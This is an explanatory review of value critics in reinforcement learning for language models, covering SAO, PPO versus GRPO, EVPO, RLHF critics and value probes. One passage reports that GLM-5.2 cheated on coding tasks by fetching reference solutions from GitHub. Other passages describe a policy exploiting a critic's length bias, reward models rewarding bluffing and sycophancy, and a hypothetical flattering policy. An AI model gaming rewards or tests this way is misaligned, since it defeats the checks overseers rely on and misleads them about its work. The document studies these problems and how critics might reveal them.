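*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, SAO, and states that it was part of GLM-5.2's agentic training. This is close to a first-hand account, because the two lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai and all four authors appear in the GLM-5 author list in Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. The repository names the team's training software, slime, but does not mention a critic.

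Z.ai kept the method for its next model, GLM-5.3. SiliconANGLE reports that the company built the model's training stack on slime and SAO, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also lists SAO in the training recipe. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, to post-training.

The GLM releases don't show how much the critic contributed. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 62.0 for GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.2 also has a much longer context and a modified architecture, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a larger and more varied set of tasks.

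Other teams, including those behind T1 and S3AC, train agents with critics. *ClawGym II* (2026) treats PPO and GRPO as the two mainstream options for agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the reinforcement learning algorithms behind their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were trained with critics.

### Why long tasks make groups awkward

In the simplest training loop, the policy generates a whole batch of rollouts before the trainer updates it. If one agent finishes in five minutes and another takes three hours, much of the hardware sits idle until the slower one finishes. Asynchronous training avoids this by using rollouts as they arrive while others are still running. Z.ai had already built such a system for its previous generation, as *GLM-5* (2026) describes.

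Grouping attempts brings back some of the waiting, because GRPO can't compute an advantage until every attempt at a prompt has finished. Suppose eight attempts have independent, exponentially distributed running times with a mean of one hour. The slowest takes $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac18 \approx 2.7$ hours on average, so attempts wait an average of 1.7 hours after finishing. Meanwhile the trainer keeps updating the policy with other data, so the version that produced the waiting attempts becomes increasingly outdated.

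DeepLearning.AI's report gives another reason for Z.ai's switch. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team divided each attempt into pieces, which made averaging across attempts difficult. A group average is a natural baseline when eight answers start from the same prefix, but the middle pieces of eight coding sessions start from eight different states of a project. A critic doesn't need a shared starting point, because it can predict a value from any prefix.

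Some settings, such as learning from live users, also provide only one attempt per prompt. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the rewarded style changed during training, for example from cute to classical. The version with a critic recovered faster after each change than one whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from before the change.

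### The SAO recipe

SAO uses one rollout per prompt. This removes the waiting but makes the updates noisy unless the critic is good, so most of the recipe concerns the critic:

- The critic first trains on a large set of rollouts, before reinforcement learning begins.
- During reinforcement learning, the trainer updates the critic twice for every update of the policy, so that the critic keeps up.
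- The critic's attention layers, which move information between tokens, stay frozen. In pilot runs these layers caused most of the critic's unusually large gradients.
- GAE skips text that the policy did not write, such as the output of a command. It compares the value at the last token of one action with the value at the first token of the next.

Under the last rule, if the agent runs a test that passes, the critic's predicted value may jump when the result arrives, and GAE credits that jump to the end of the action that started the test. The jump therefore reflects what the agent learned from its environment as well as how good its action was.

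SAO also drops any token whose probability under the current policy differs too much from its probability when the agent wrote it. In the math experiments, the trainer kept only tokens for which the ratio of these two probabilities was between 0.7 and 6. PPO's clipping, by contrast, ignores a token outside its range only when the update would push the ratio further out.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python while solving math problems. GRPO alone collapsed after about 160 steps, so the useful baseline is GRPO with SAO's token filter. SAO scored 3.8 to 4.3 points higher than that baseline on four math benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8 percent and GRPO scored 27.0. The two methods performed about the same for the first 400 steps and diverged after that.

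| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with the token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| One rollout, average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The filter mattered more than the critic. Adding the filter to GRPO raised the four math scores by 8 to 16 points, partly because it stopped training from collapsing. SAO's lead on AIME 2025 is about one problem, since the test has only 30.

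The comparison with GRPO also changes both the critic and the number of prompts. Both methods used 128 rollouts per batch, but SAO spread them over 128 prompts and GRPO over 16. Choi and colleagues found that more prompts make the gradient less noisy even without a critic. The last row of the table suggests that this alone can't explain SAO's lead, since that version also used one rollout per prompt and did far worse. But its baseline was weak, because it averaged the last eight rewards for the same prompt, and most of those came from older versions of the policy.

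SAO relies much less than VAPO on changes in the critic's predictions. It sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, so even at the first token the final reward keeps a direct weight of about 0.51, compared with about two billionths in VAPO. SAO's results therefore don't require a critic that follows every step of the reasoning. However, Hou and colleagues found that a value for each token worked better than one for each turn, scoring 66.8 on BeyondAIME after 400 steps against at most 62.8.

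### What happens without the pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's critic or the procedure for pretraining it, so *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, reproduced the method on Qwen3-4B without pretraining the critic. The critic started as a copy of the policy and had only ten steps of warm-up.

The table shows how far this version was ahead of GRPO, in percentage points, averaged over three years of AIME problems.

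| Task | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Math in a single response | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Math with a Python tool, over several turns | −6.0 | +1.4 |

The critic was useless at first, with an explained variance of about −3 on single-response math and −5 on tool use when policy updates began. Its explained variance reached zero around step 30 on math and step 36 on tool use.

Bai and colleagues conclude that a critic suits agents better than single responses. They reason that a tool-using rollout contains a plan, several calls and perhaps a late mistake, all sharing one reward, while a single solution has less structure to separate. The claim about single solutions is doubtful, because sampled continuations show that one step can decide a math solution. The usual critics mostly fail to detect those steps, which would explain the result equally well. The final lead of 1.4 points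 is also weak evidence for either explanation.

Their method, Li2SAO, starts with groups and switches to single rollouts once the critic passes two accuracy thresholds. It matched or beat GRPO early in training and reached higher scores later. While it uses groups, the critic learns to predict the return minus the group's average, so a prediction of 0.2 means that the rollout is expected to do better than the policy usually does on that prompt, not that it has a 20 percent chance of success.

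### How batch size changes the answer

Wei and colleagues studied when each method performs better. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, they varied the batch size, the length of the task and how much PPO relied on its critic. They kept the rest of the policy update the same for both methods.

They judge a gradient estimate by its direction, because common optimizers are largely insensitive to its length. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\mu$ the average of a method's estimates. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and $g$, so it is 1 if $\mu$ points in the same direction as $g$. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of $\mu$.

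An estimate from a batch of $B$ rollouts has an average component of $c\,\|\mu\|$ along $g$. Averaging over the batch divides the variance by $B$, so the estimate's mean squared length is $\|\mu\|^2(1 + \nu/B)$. Dividing the component by the typical length gives the approximate cosine between the batch estimate and the true gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

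Larger batches reduce the noise term $\nu/B$, but they can't raise the cosine above $c$. A critic can lower $\nu$, but bootstrapping from an inaccurate one also lowers $c$.

Take invented values of $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ for PPO, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$ for GRPO. With 256 rollouts, PPO's cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 16,384 rollouts, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.90. The two are equal at the batch size

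$$B^* = \frac{r\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - r},$$

where $r$ is the square of PPO's alignment divided by the square of GRPO's. Here $r$ is 0.64 and $B^*$ is about 4,300. If PPO bootstraps less, its alignment approaches GRPO's, the denominator shrinks, and the crossover moves to larger batches or disappears.

Longer tasks can also make the gradient estimate noisier. Without a baseline, the estimate from one rollout is the final reward times a sum of $H$ terms, one for each action. Each term averages zero given everything before it, so the expected squared length of the sum equals the sum of the terms' expected squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CH$. This bound allows the noise to grow in proportion to the number of actions but doesn't prove that it will. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO's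 measured noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

Each number in the table is the batch size at and above which PPO no longer led in training. The parameter $\alpha$ sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, so a larger $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping.

| Task | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | 16, GRPO leads | 16, GRPO leads | 16, GRPO leads |
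| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | 4,096, GRPO leads | 16,384, tie | PPO leads throughout |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | 256, tie | PPO leads throughout | PPO leads throughout |
| Math, one response | 1,024, GRPO leads | 1,024, tie | 256, tie |
| Command-line agents | not tested | 2,048, tie | 2,048, tie |

For command-line agents, PPO, which trains a critic, led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts. At 2,048, all methods were within 0.6 points of each other. SAO uses batches of 128, which is in the range where a critic helped. In math, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ still led at 256, but no version led at 1,024 or 4,096.

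The critic also saved computation when batches were small. On the agent tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342 for GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation. Since generating rollouts took about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU time in these runs, a critic becomes more attractive as agents take longer to finish.

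The agent results call for caution because they come from a single 4-billion-parameter model with one training run per setting. The critics were also given extra information, which was the hidden tests and target state for agent tasks, and the correct answer with a worked solution for math. An ordinary critic without this information might lose its lead at smaller batches.

In the control tasks, turning off bootstrapping entirely gave almost the same results as $\alpha = 1.5$. A critic used only as a baseline was therefore enough to produce most of PPO's advantage there.

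### Long control tasks without language

An earlier comparison, *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger case for critics. It compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five standard control tasks, using ten runs per setting. PPO with a critic clearly won on four, including HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid. The exception was CartPole, a short pole-balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated.

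The experimental design favored PPO. These tasks have no prompts, so each GRPO group was eight episodes that happened to run in parallel and might not have begun in the same state. PPO also discounted later rewards and could update before an episode ended, while GRPO had to wait for the full return. Wei and colleagues removed these differences by starting all episodes in a group from the same state and giving a single reward at the end. PPO kept its lead on the longest HalfCheetah task when it bootstrapped lightly, so the critic's advantage on that task does not depend on badly formed groups.

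### A rule for switching the critic off

A developer who already has a critic could decide during training whether to use it. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose using the critic when its explained variance is positive and the average reward of the batch otherwise.

Their argument assumes a single reward at the end, no discounting and $\lambda = 1$. The return is then $G = V(s) + \epsilon$, where $V(s)$ is the true value and $\epsilon$ is the luck of the remaining tokens, with variance $R$. The critic predicts $V(s) + \delta$, where the error $\delta$ has variance $P_A$ and is independent of the luck. Let $P_B$ be the variance of the true values across the batch, which is the error from using one average for all of them. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the return leaves a variance of $R + P_A$, and subtracting the average leaves $R + P_B$. The explained variance is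 therefore

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{R + P_A}{R + P_B} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}.$$

The number is positive exactly when the critic's error is smaller than the error of the average. Randomness shrinks it but never changes its sign.

Pan and colleagues tested the rule on two grid puzzles, a simulated online shop and competition math, with Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives each method's best validation success rate, in percent. StarPO-S is a version of PPO for multi-turn tasks.

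| Task | Before training | PPO | StarPO-S | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9 | 31.4 | 45.5 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 13.3 | 61.1 | 35.9 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 2.5 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| Math | 33.2 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 41.6 |

As in the other comparisons, critics were far ahead on tasks with several turns and no better on single-response math. Each test used only 32 problems, sampled 16 times, so EVPO's 3.1-point lead over DAPO in math amounts to about one problem. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, PPO's explained variance stayed near or below zero for roughly the first 150 steps. EVPO's switching rule should help in this situation, and switching at zero worked better than at any of the four other thresholds tested, which ranged from −0.2 to 0.2.

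The proof is weaker in practice because it uses the true explained variance, while the trainer has only an estimate, whose sign can easily be wrong when there are few rollouts per prompt. Choosing the baseline after seeing the rewards also makes it depend on each response's own reward. This breaks the independence condition that keeps a baseline from biasing the update, though the bias may be small.

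The choice of rollouts used to compute explained variance matters even more. EVPO's algorithm computes it separately for each prompt, so telling easy prompts from hard ones doesn't raise a critic's score. Most training logs pool all prompts, so a critic can score well using information that GRPO's group averages already contain. This may be why the policy in Bai and colleagues' math runs with a critic fell behind GRPO after step 50, even though the critic had positive explained variance from about step 30.

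EVPO saves no memory because it keeps training the critic even while the policy update ignores it. But researchers can inspect the critic at every stage of training, along with a record of when its predictions were worse than an average.

### Which critics anyone can inspect

Whether a model is trained with a critic now depends largely on the workload. A model trained on short math problems in large batches probably never had one, while an agent trained on long tasks may well have had one. Even when a critic exists, outsiders usually can't inspect it. For example, anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, but SAO's value model remains private.

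Wei and colleagues gave their critics the correct answer. This may make the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't change the quantity a critic should predict, because the question already determines the answer and the policy still doesn't receive it. If such a critic's value drops at a wrong number, the critic may only have compared that number with the answer, so the drop isn't evidence that the policy represents the mistake.

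GLM-5.2 would have been a good subject for such a reading. According to DeepLearning.AI's report, it cheated on coding tasks more often than GLM-5.1, for example by fetching reference solutions from GitHub. Z.ai responded by filtering for suspicious tool calls and having a second language model judge the flagged ones. The report does not mention anyone checking whether the critic's predictions rose when the agent cheated.

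## How much did the critic in RLHF ever reveal about a model's goal?

A critic trained in RLHF predicted the score that the current policy would get from a reward model, so its predictions could reveal what kind of text training rewarded, though critics have limited accuracy in long reasoning. The predictions revealed much less about the policy's goal, because two policies with different goals can get the same scores and produce the same critic.

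### From reward model to critic

The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on pairs of ranked responses to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

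where $y_w$ is the response that the contractors preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The critic began as a copy of this reward model.

OpenAI used a critic with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters had been unstable in training, which made it a poor starting point for a critic, and it would have required far more computation. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of its critic, so a researcher studying the critic's hidden states would have been looking at a different and much smaller model.

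The low scores that a reward model gives to unfinished text, which disrupt PPO in long reasoning, also make a freshly copied critic misleading to read. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces earlier OpenAI work on summarization, prints a reward model's output at each token of one short response. The outputs are −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 a few tokens later and 0.65 at the end. A critic freshly copied from this reward model gives the same outputs. Anyone reading the critic at this stage would see a steep rise toward the end of the response and might look for a cause in the text, but the rise is there because the earlier outputs were never trained.

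*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared this starting point for the critic with starting from the fine-tuned language model. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, training converged to similar results from both. The comparison used the policies' training curves, so it remains open whether the two critics came to rely on the same features of the text.

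### What the number contained

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sums up a critic's output as the reward that remains from a given point. With InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the reference model, that was

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} \;\middle|\; s_t\right].$$

The penalties can make the critic's prediction rise for reasons unrelated to quality. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. If the logarithm averages 0.1 per token and 200 tokens remain, the expected penalties total $0.02 \times 0.1 \times 200 = 0.4$. This remaining total falls to zero as the policy writes those tokens, so an accurate critic's prediction rises by 0.4 on average even if the expected score stays the same. A researcher would need to subtract this increase before interpreting a slow rise as improvement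 in the response.

Comparing predictions between prompts is the most reliable use of a critic when rewards are right-or-wrong, but in RLHF such comparisons would be ambiguous even with a perfect critic. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. OpenAI shifted all scores so that example answers written by its contractors averaged zero, which sets the overall level but not the level for each prompt. If a critic predicts 2 for a cooking question and 0.5 for a legal one, the policy may be better at cooking, or the reward model may score all answers to that cooking question higher.

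Some of InstructGPT's training bypassed the critic. During reinforcement learning, the final models also trained on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, because PPO alone had made them worse at some standard language tests. This extra training changed the policy's weights without going through the reward, so nothing trained the critic to represent it.

Within these limits, a critic should learn to predict the reward model's scores, including its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues looked at test cases where their reward models' scores differed most from human judgments. The English model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to responses that sounded helpful but contained falsehoods. When a user asked for a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, it scored an answer that wrongly called the dish a porridge above one that asked for more details. If a critic predicted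 this reward well, its value estimate would rise when a draft began to bluff and fall when the draft admitted ignorance.

Someone who noticed that pattern would have learned something important about the training, but they could have learned much the same from the reward model by scoring finished answers with and without the bluff. The critic would also show where in the response the expected score changed, but this is what critics have done worst at when tested on reasoning tasks.

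A critic's predictions also don't distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with standard PPO, the policy learned patterns that received unusually high scores, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find its responses correspondingly better. An accurate critic would have predicted those high scores without indicating that anything had gone wrong.

### Two policies with the same critic

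Two hypothetical policies have finished training. One agrees with whatever the user believes, and the other gives the accurate answer. The user was right in every training prompt, so both learned to write the same responses with the same probabilities. The reward was 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for a false one, with no penalties.

| The user believes that water on a mountain boils at | Agreeing policy | Accurate policy |
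|---|---|---|
| a lower temperature (true, seen in training) | agrees, reward 1 | agrees, reward 1 |
| a higher temperature (false, not seen in training) | agrees, reward 0 | disagrees, reward 1 |

If we now freeze both policies and train a separate critic for each on the training prompts, with the same initial weights and random seed, the two critics will end up with identical weights. This is because the policies write identical responses, which earn identical rewards, so the critics learn from identical data.

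The two critics must then also agree on the mountain question with the false belief, although the true value is 0 for the agreeing policy and 1 for the accurate one. Whatever value they predict is therefore wrong for at least one policy. No analysis of the critics' outputs or hidden states could show which critic belonged to which policy, because they do not differ in either.

The critic learns to distinguish the two goals only where the training data separates them. If 5 percent of the training prompts came from mistaken users, the agreeing policy would average a reward of 0.95 instead of 1, and its critic would learn to predict low rewards on those prompts. But the rewards would already show the problem, and anyone reading the responses would see the policy endorse false claims.

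The example works only if the two policies write the same text. If they wrote different responses to a prompt but earned the same average reward, their values would match at the prompt but could differ further into the response. The example also assumes that each critic is a separate network from its policy. A value head on the policy's own network reads the policy's hidden states, which may differ between a model that tracks the user's opinion and one that tracks the facts. In that design, though, the information is in the hidden states, and the value head is only one way of reading them.

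### Using a leftover critic to choose words

There is good evidence that RLHF critics held usable information about reward. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used critics left over from PPO to improve a policy's writing after training. They say developers usually discard the critic or release only the policy.

A critic rates prefixes, so it doesn't directly rank possible next tokens. To compare two tokens, one has to append each to the text, run the critic on both results and subtract each token's own penalty. Liu and colleagues went further and looked several tokens ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. To choose a single token, their program, PPO-MCTS, repeats these steps up to 50 times:

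- Starting from the current text, it follows promising tokens until it reaches a prefix that it has not yet examined.
- It adds the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
- It runs the critic on the new prefix.
- It passes the prediction back along the path and updates the averages there.

At each fork, the search follows the token $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\; \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}.$$

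Here $Q(s,a)$ summarizes the critic's predictions for the text that follows this token, $N$ counts visits to a prefix, $s'$ is the prefix with the token added, and $c$ is a constant. The search favors tokens that lead to high predictions and likely tokens it has rarely tried. It then outputs a token it visited often.

In the main test, GPT-2 Large had to continue a negative opening with up to 20 tokens of positive text, or the reverse. The reward model was an automatic sentiment classifier. The table shows the results for positive text. Lower perplexity means that another language model assigned the text a higher probability, which is a sign of more natural text.

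| How the continuation was chosen | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the PPO policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Critic picks among 50 finished continuations | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Reward model picks among finished continuations | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Critic rates candidates one token ahead | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |

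For negative text, the search with the critic raised success from 65.3 to 91.1 percent. Human judges also favored the search, though less decisively, finding its continuation more positive in 49 percent of comparisons and the policy's in 27 percent.

Some of the gain did not come from the critic. When the search could consider only one candidate token at each step, the program always wrote the policy's most likely token, so the critic had no influence, and success was already 64.1 percent. Letting the critic guide a wider search added about 23 points, which is still a large effect.

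The reward model could supply most of what helped the search, reaching 81.0 percent on its own. The critic did nearly six points better, probably because it had learned to judge unfinished text. It was useless at the end of a continuation, where its choice among 50 finished texts was no better than chance. This may be because, as Liu and colleagues point out, PPO doesn't train the critic to match the reward after the last token. A critic's outputs are therefore worth reading only at positions that its training covered.

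With nine times more PPO steps, ordinary sampling from the policy reached 86.3 percent, about the same as the search, though the text was less natural. The critic from the short run evidently contained information about how to earn reward that the policy had not yet learned to use. A critic is therefore useful for guessing how further training will change a policy. But this critic would have been a poor description of the policy at that moment, since nearly half of the policy's continuations missed the target.

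The gains were smaller in the task closest to ordinary RLHF, a chatbot based on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753 and the win rate with human judges by 5 percentage points. When the critic was used only to rate candidates one token ahead, the reward fell to 0.895. This method ignored the probabilities the policy assigned to its top candidates, so the text may have suffered for that reason rather than because the critic ranked them badly. Still, looking one token ahead is the simplest way to compare actions with a critic, and it worked poorly in chat.

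The predictions of the chatbot's critic also had an unknown scale, because its training had rescaled the rewards in every batch. Although Liu and colleagues had trained the critic themselves, they could not convert its predictions into units of reward. They therefore could not add the predictions to the penalties, as the formula requires, and had to leave the penalties out.

### When the critic becomes the reward

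Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, froze a critic from PPO training on math problems and used its prediction at the end of each solution as the only reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter policy. The original reward came from an automatic check of the answer, so this was not RLHF, but the experiment shows how a critic's predictions can diverge from the reward it was trained to predict.

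Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, the critic rated the correct one higher about 84 percent of the time. But when attempts at a problem had the same outcome, it tended to rate the longer ones lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and rating. A policy trained on the critic's raw ratings exploited this. Within 100 steps, its responses were 73 percent shorter and it had practically stopped reasoning.

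Li and colleagues then corrected the ratings for length and converted them to pass or fail. Training became stable, and the policy averaged 41.1 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for a policy trained with the real answer check. The match is less impressive than it sounds because both policies started at 40.0, and training with the real check added only 1.8 points.

A researcher who found the length bias in the critic might have concluded that training rewarded short solutions, but the answer check gave no credit for brevity. A pattern in a critic's predictions can come from the reward, from the policy's strengths and weaknesses, or from the critic's own errors. Scoring matched responses with the original reward function would expose an error like this one, if someone has kept it.

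### Reading the reward model instead

Studying the reward model is a more direct way to learn what training rewarded than studying the critic. The reward model stays fixed, and its output doesn't depend on the policy's skill. Researchers have tested the behavior of reward models extensively, but *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes work on their internal mechanisms as "almost non-existent" and offers a software library for studying them.

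The library exploits the simple last layer. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final hidden state, $r = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b$, and the hidden state is itself the sum of what each part of the network has added to it. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per part:

$$r = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} + \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell}\right) + b,$$

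where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{embed}}$ comes from the input embedding, and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{attn}}_{\ell}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell}$ come from the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$. This is called linear attribution. A critic with a linear value head splits in the same way, so the method's strengths and weaknesses carry over to critics.

Nadaf applied the method to two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of responses. In Skywork, the last few feed-forward layers made the largest contributions in nearly every pair, which could mean that the model computes its preferences in those layers.

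Nadaf also tested the parts causally by running the model on the preferred response, replacing one part's activity with its activity on the rejected response, and measuring how much the score changed. If attribution identified the important parts, its ranking of the 64 parts would agree with the ranking from this test. Instead, the rank correlation averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For one pair about helpfulness, Skywork's last feed-forward layer contributed most to the score, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect.

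This result rests on six cases, one pair for each of three qualities in each model. Some disagreement is expected because everything later in the network depends on the first layer, so disturbing it can change the score drastically even if it has no part in judging helpfulness. The experiment is a good reason not to infer causes from attribution alone, but it doesn't show where the preference forms.

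Attempts to identify which concepts raise the reward model's score had a similar problem. Nadaf extracted directions in Skywork's hidden states for six concepts, such as agreement, verbosity and confidence. Agreement lined up best with the weights $\mathbf{w}$ (a cosine of 0.34), and adding it to the hidden state raised the score the most. This suggests that the model rewards flattery, yet when the library tested Skywork on pairs of actual responses, the model strongly penalized sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Both results may be true, because agreeing with someone isn't always flattery and the sycophancy test used only two pairs, but reporting either one alone would risk misleading readers.

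The steering test is also weaker than it appears. For all six concepts, the score changed by 2.8 to 3 times the cosine. Adding the directions close to the output should produce this pattern, because the effect there follows from the cosine by arithmetic and so provides no separate evidence. Hedging and confidence are near opposites, yet both raised the score, so the extracted directions may share something other than the concepts they are named after.

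### How few critics anyone has read

Direct studies of what a language model's critic responds to are rare, and the closest ones are not about RLHF. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* shows a critic's predictions token by token on math solutions. At the last token, the critic predicted whether the answer was right with a calibration error of 0.061, lower than the 0.160 of the best of the 14 models that stated their confidence in words. Earlier in the solution, its prediction fell when the text ran into a contradiction, turned to guessing or trying cases one by one, or used up tokens without making progress.

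Interpretability researchers hoped critics would give them a list of the signs in a text that raise or lower the expected reward, and this comes close. But the paper calls these patterns preliminary observations and illustrates them with two solutions. The critic was also reacting to signs of trouble that a careful reader of the solution could have noticed too.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also analyzes a critic's predictions, and notes that methods such as GRPO don't allow this kind of analysis. Its policy is a small network that chooses which internal features of a language model to strengthen, and its critic predicts how well those interventions will work. The predictions therefore concern the steering network rather than the language model it steers.

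Published work of this kind on chat models trained with RLHF is hard to find. To test whether flattery changed a critic's value estimates before the reward model scored the finished answer, researchers would need the policy, reward model and critic from the same training run, and developers of that period rarely kept the critic.

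## Does a model trained without a critic still represent value inside?

Researchers can use the hidden states of a model trained without a critic to predict whether it will succeed, sometimes as accurately as a separate critic can. The predictions work best for telling easy prompts from hard ones and for judging an answer the model has already written. Much of this information seems to be present before reinforcement learning begins, and no experiment so far shows that the model steers toward outputs with a higher predicted chance of success.

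### A probe in place of a critic

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict some quantity from another model's hidden states while that other model stays fixed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which used GRPO. Their probe is a two-layer network that takes the hidden state from one layer of the language model and outputs a value. Apart from a discount factor very close to 1, its training loss is

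$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V(\mathbf{h}_t) - V(\mathbf{h}_{t-1})\right)^2 + \left(R - V(\mathbf{h}_T)\right)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state after $t$ tokens of the response and $R$ is the right-or-wrong reward. The terms are squared temporal-difference errors, so only the last prediction learns directly from the reward.

Xu and colleagues chose this loss because a probe that predicts the final reward directly can rely on fixed features of the question. Their main test can't show whether they avoided this, since it uses the probe's prediction at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They score these predictions by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a problem the model goes on to solve than to one it goes on to fail. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

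To see which parts of the hidden state mattered, Xu and colleagues removed the coordinates with the smallest probe weights. The AUC barely changed even after they removed 99 percent of the coordinates, which leaves about 36 of 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons and conclude that under 1 percent of neurons are enough to predict value.

A few coordinates may be enough even if others carry the same information. The coordinates of a hidden state are often correlated, so a probe retrained on 36 random ones might do nearly as well.

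The predictions are also only modestly accurate before the response begins. Across four other models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, with the amount of pruning chosen to give the best result. Question length alone had an AUC of 0.62, and on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of the response, when the probe could use the whole solution.

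### Setting the value neurons to zero

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Xu and colleagues therefore set the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, while the 7-billion-parameter model worked on the competition problems in MATH500. Without this change, its accuracy is 75.2 percent.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
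| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

The next-token neurons come from a similar probe that predicts the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is an existing method that ranks parts of a network by the size of their weights and activations.

Value neurons clearly affect the model's performance, but possibly for reasons unrelated to value. A model that had lost only its estimate of success might check its work less carefully, but it should still solve easy problems. An accuracy of 1.2 percent more likely means that the model has stopped writing coherent solutions.

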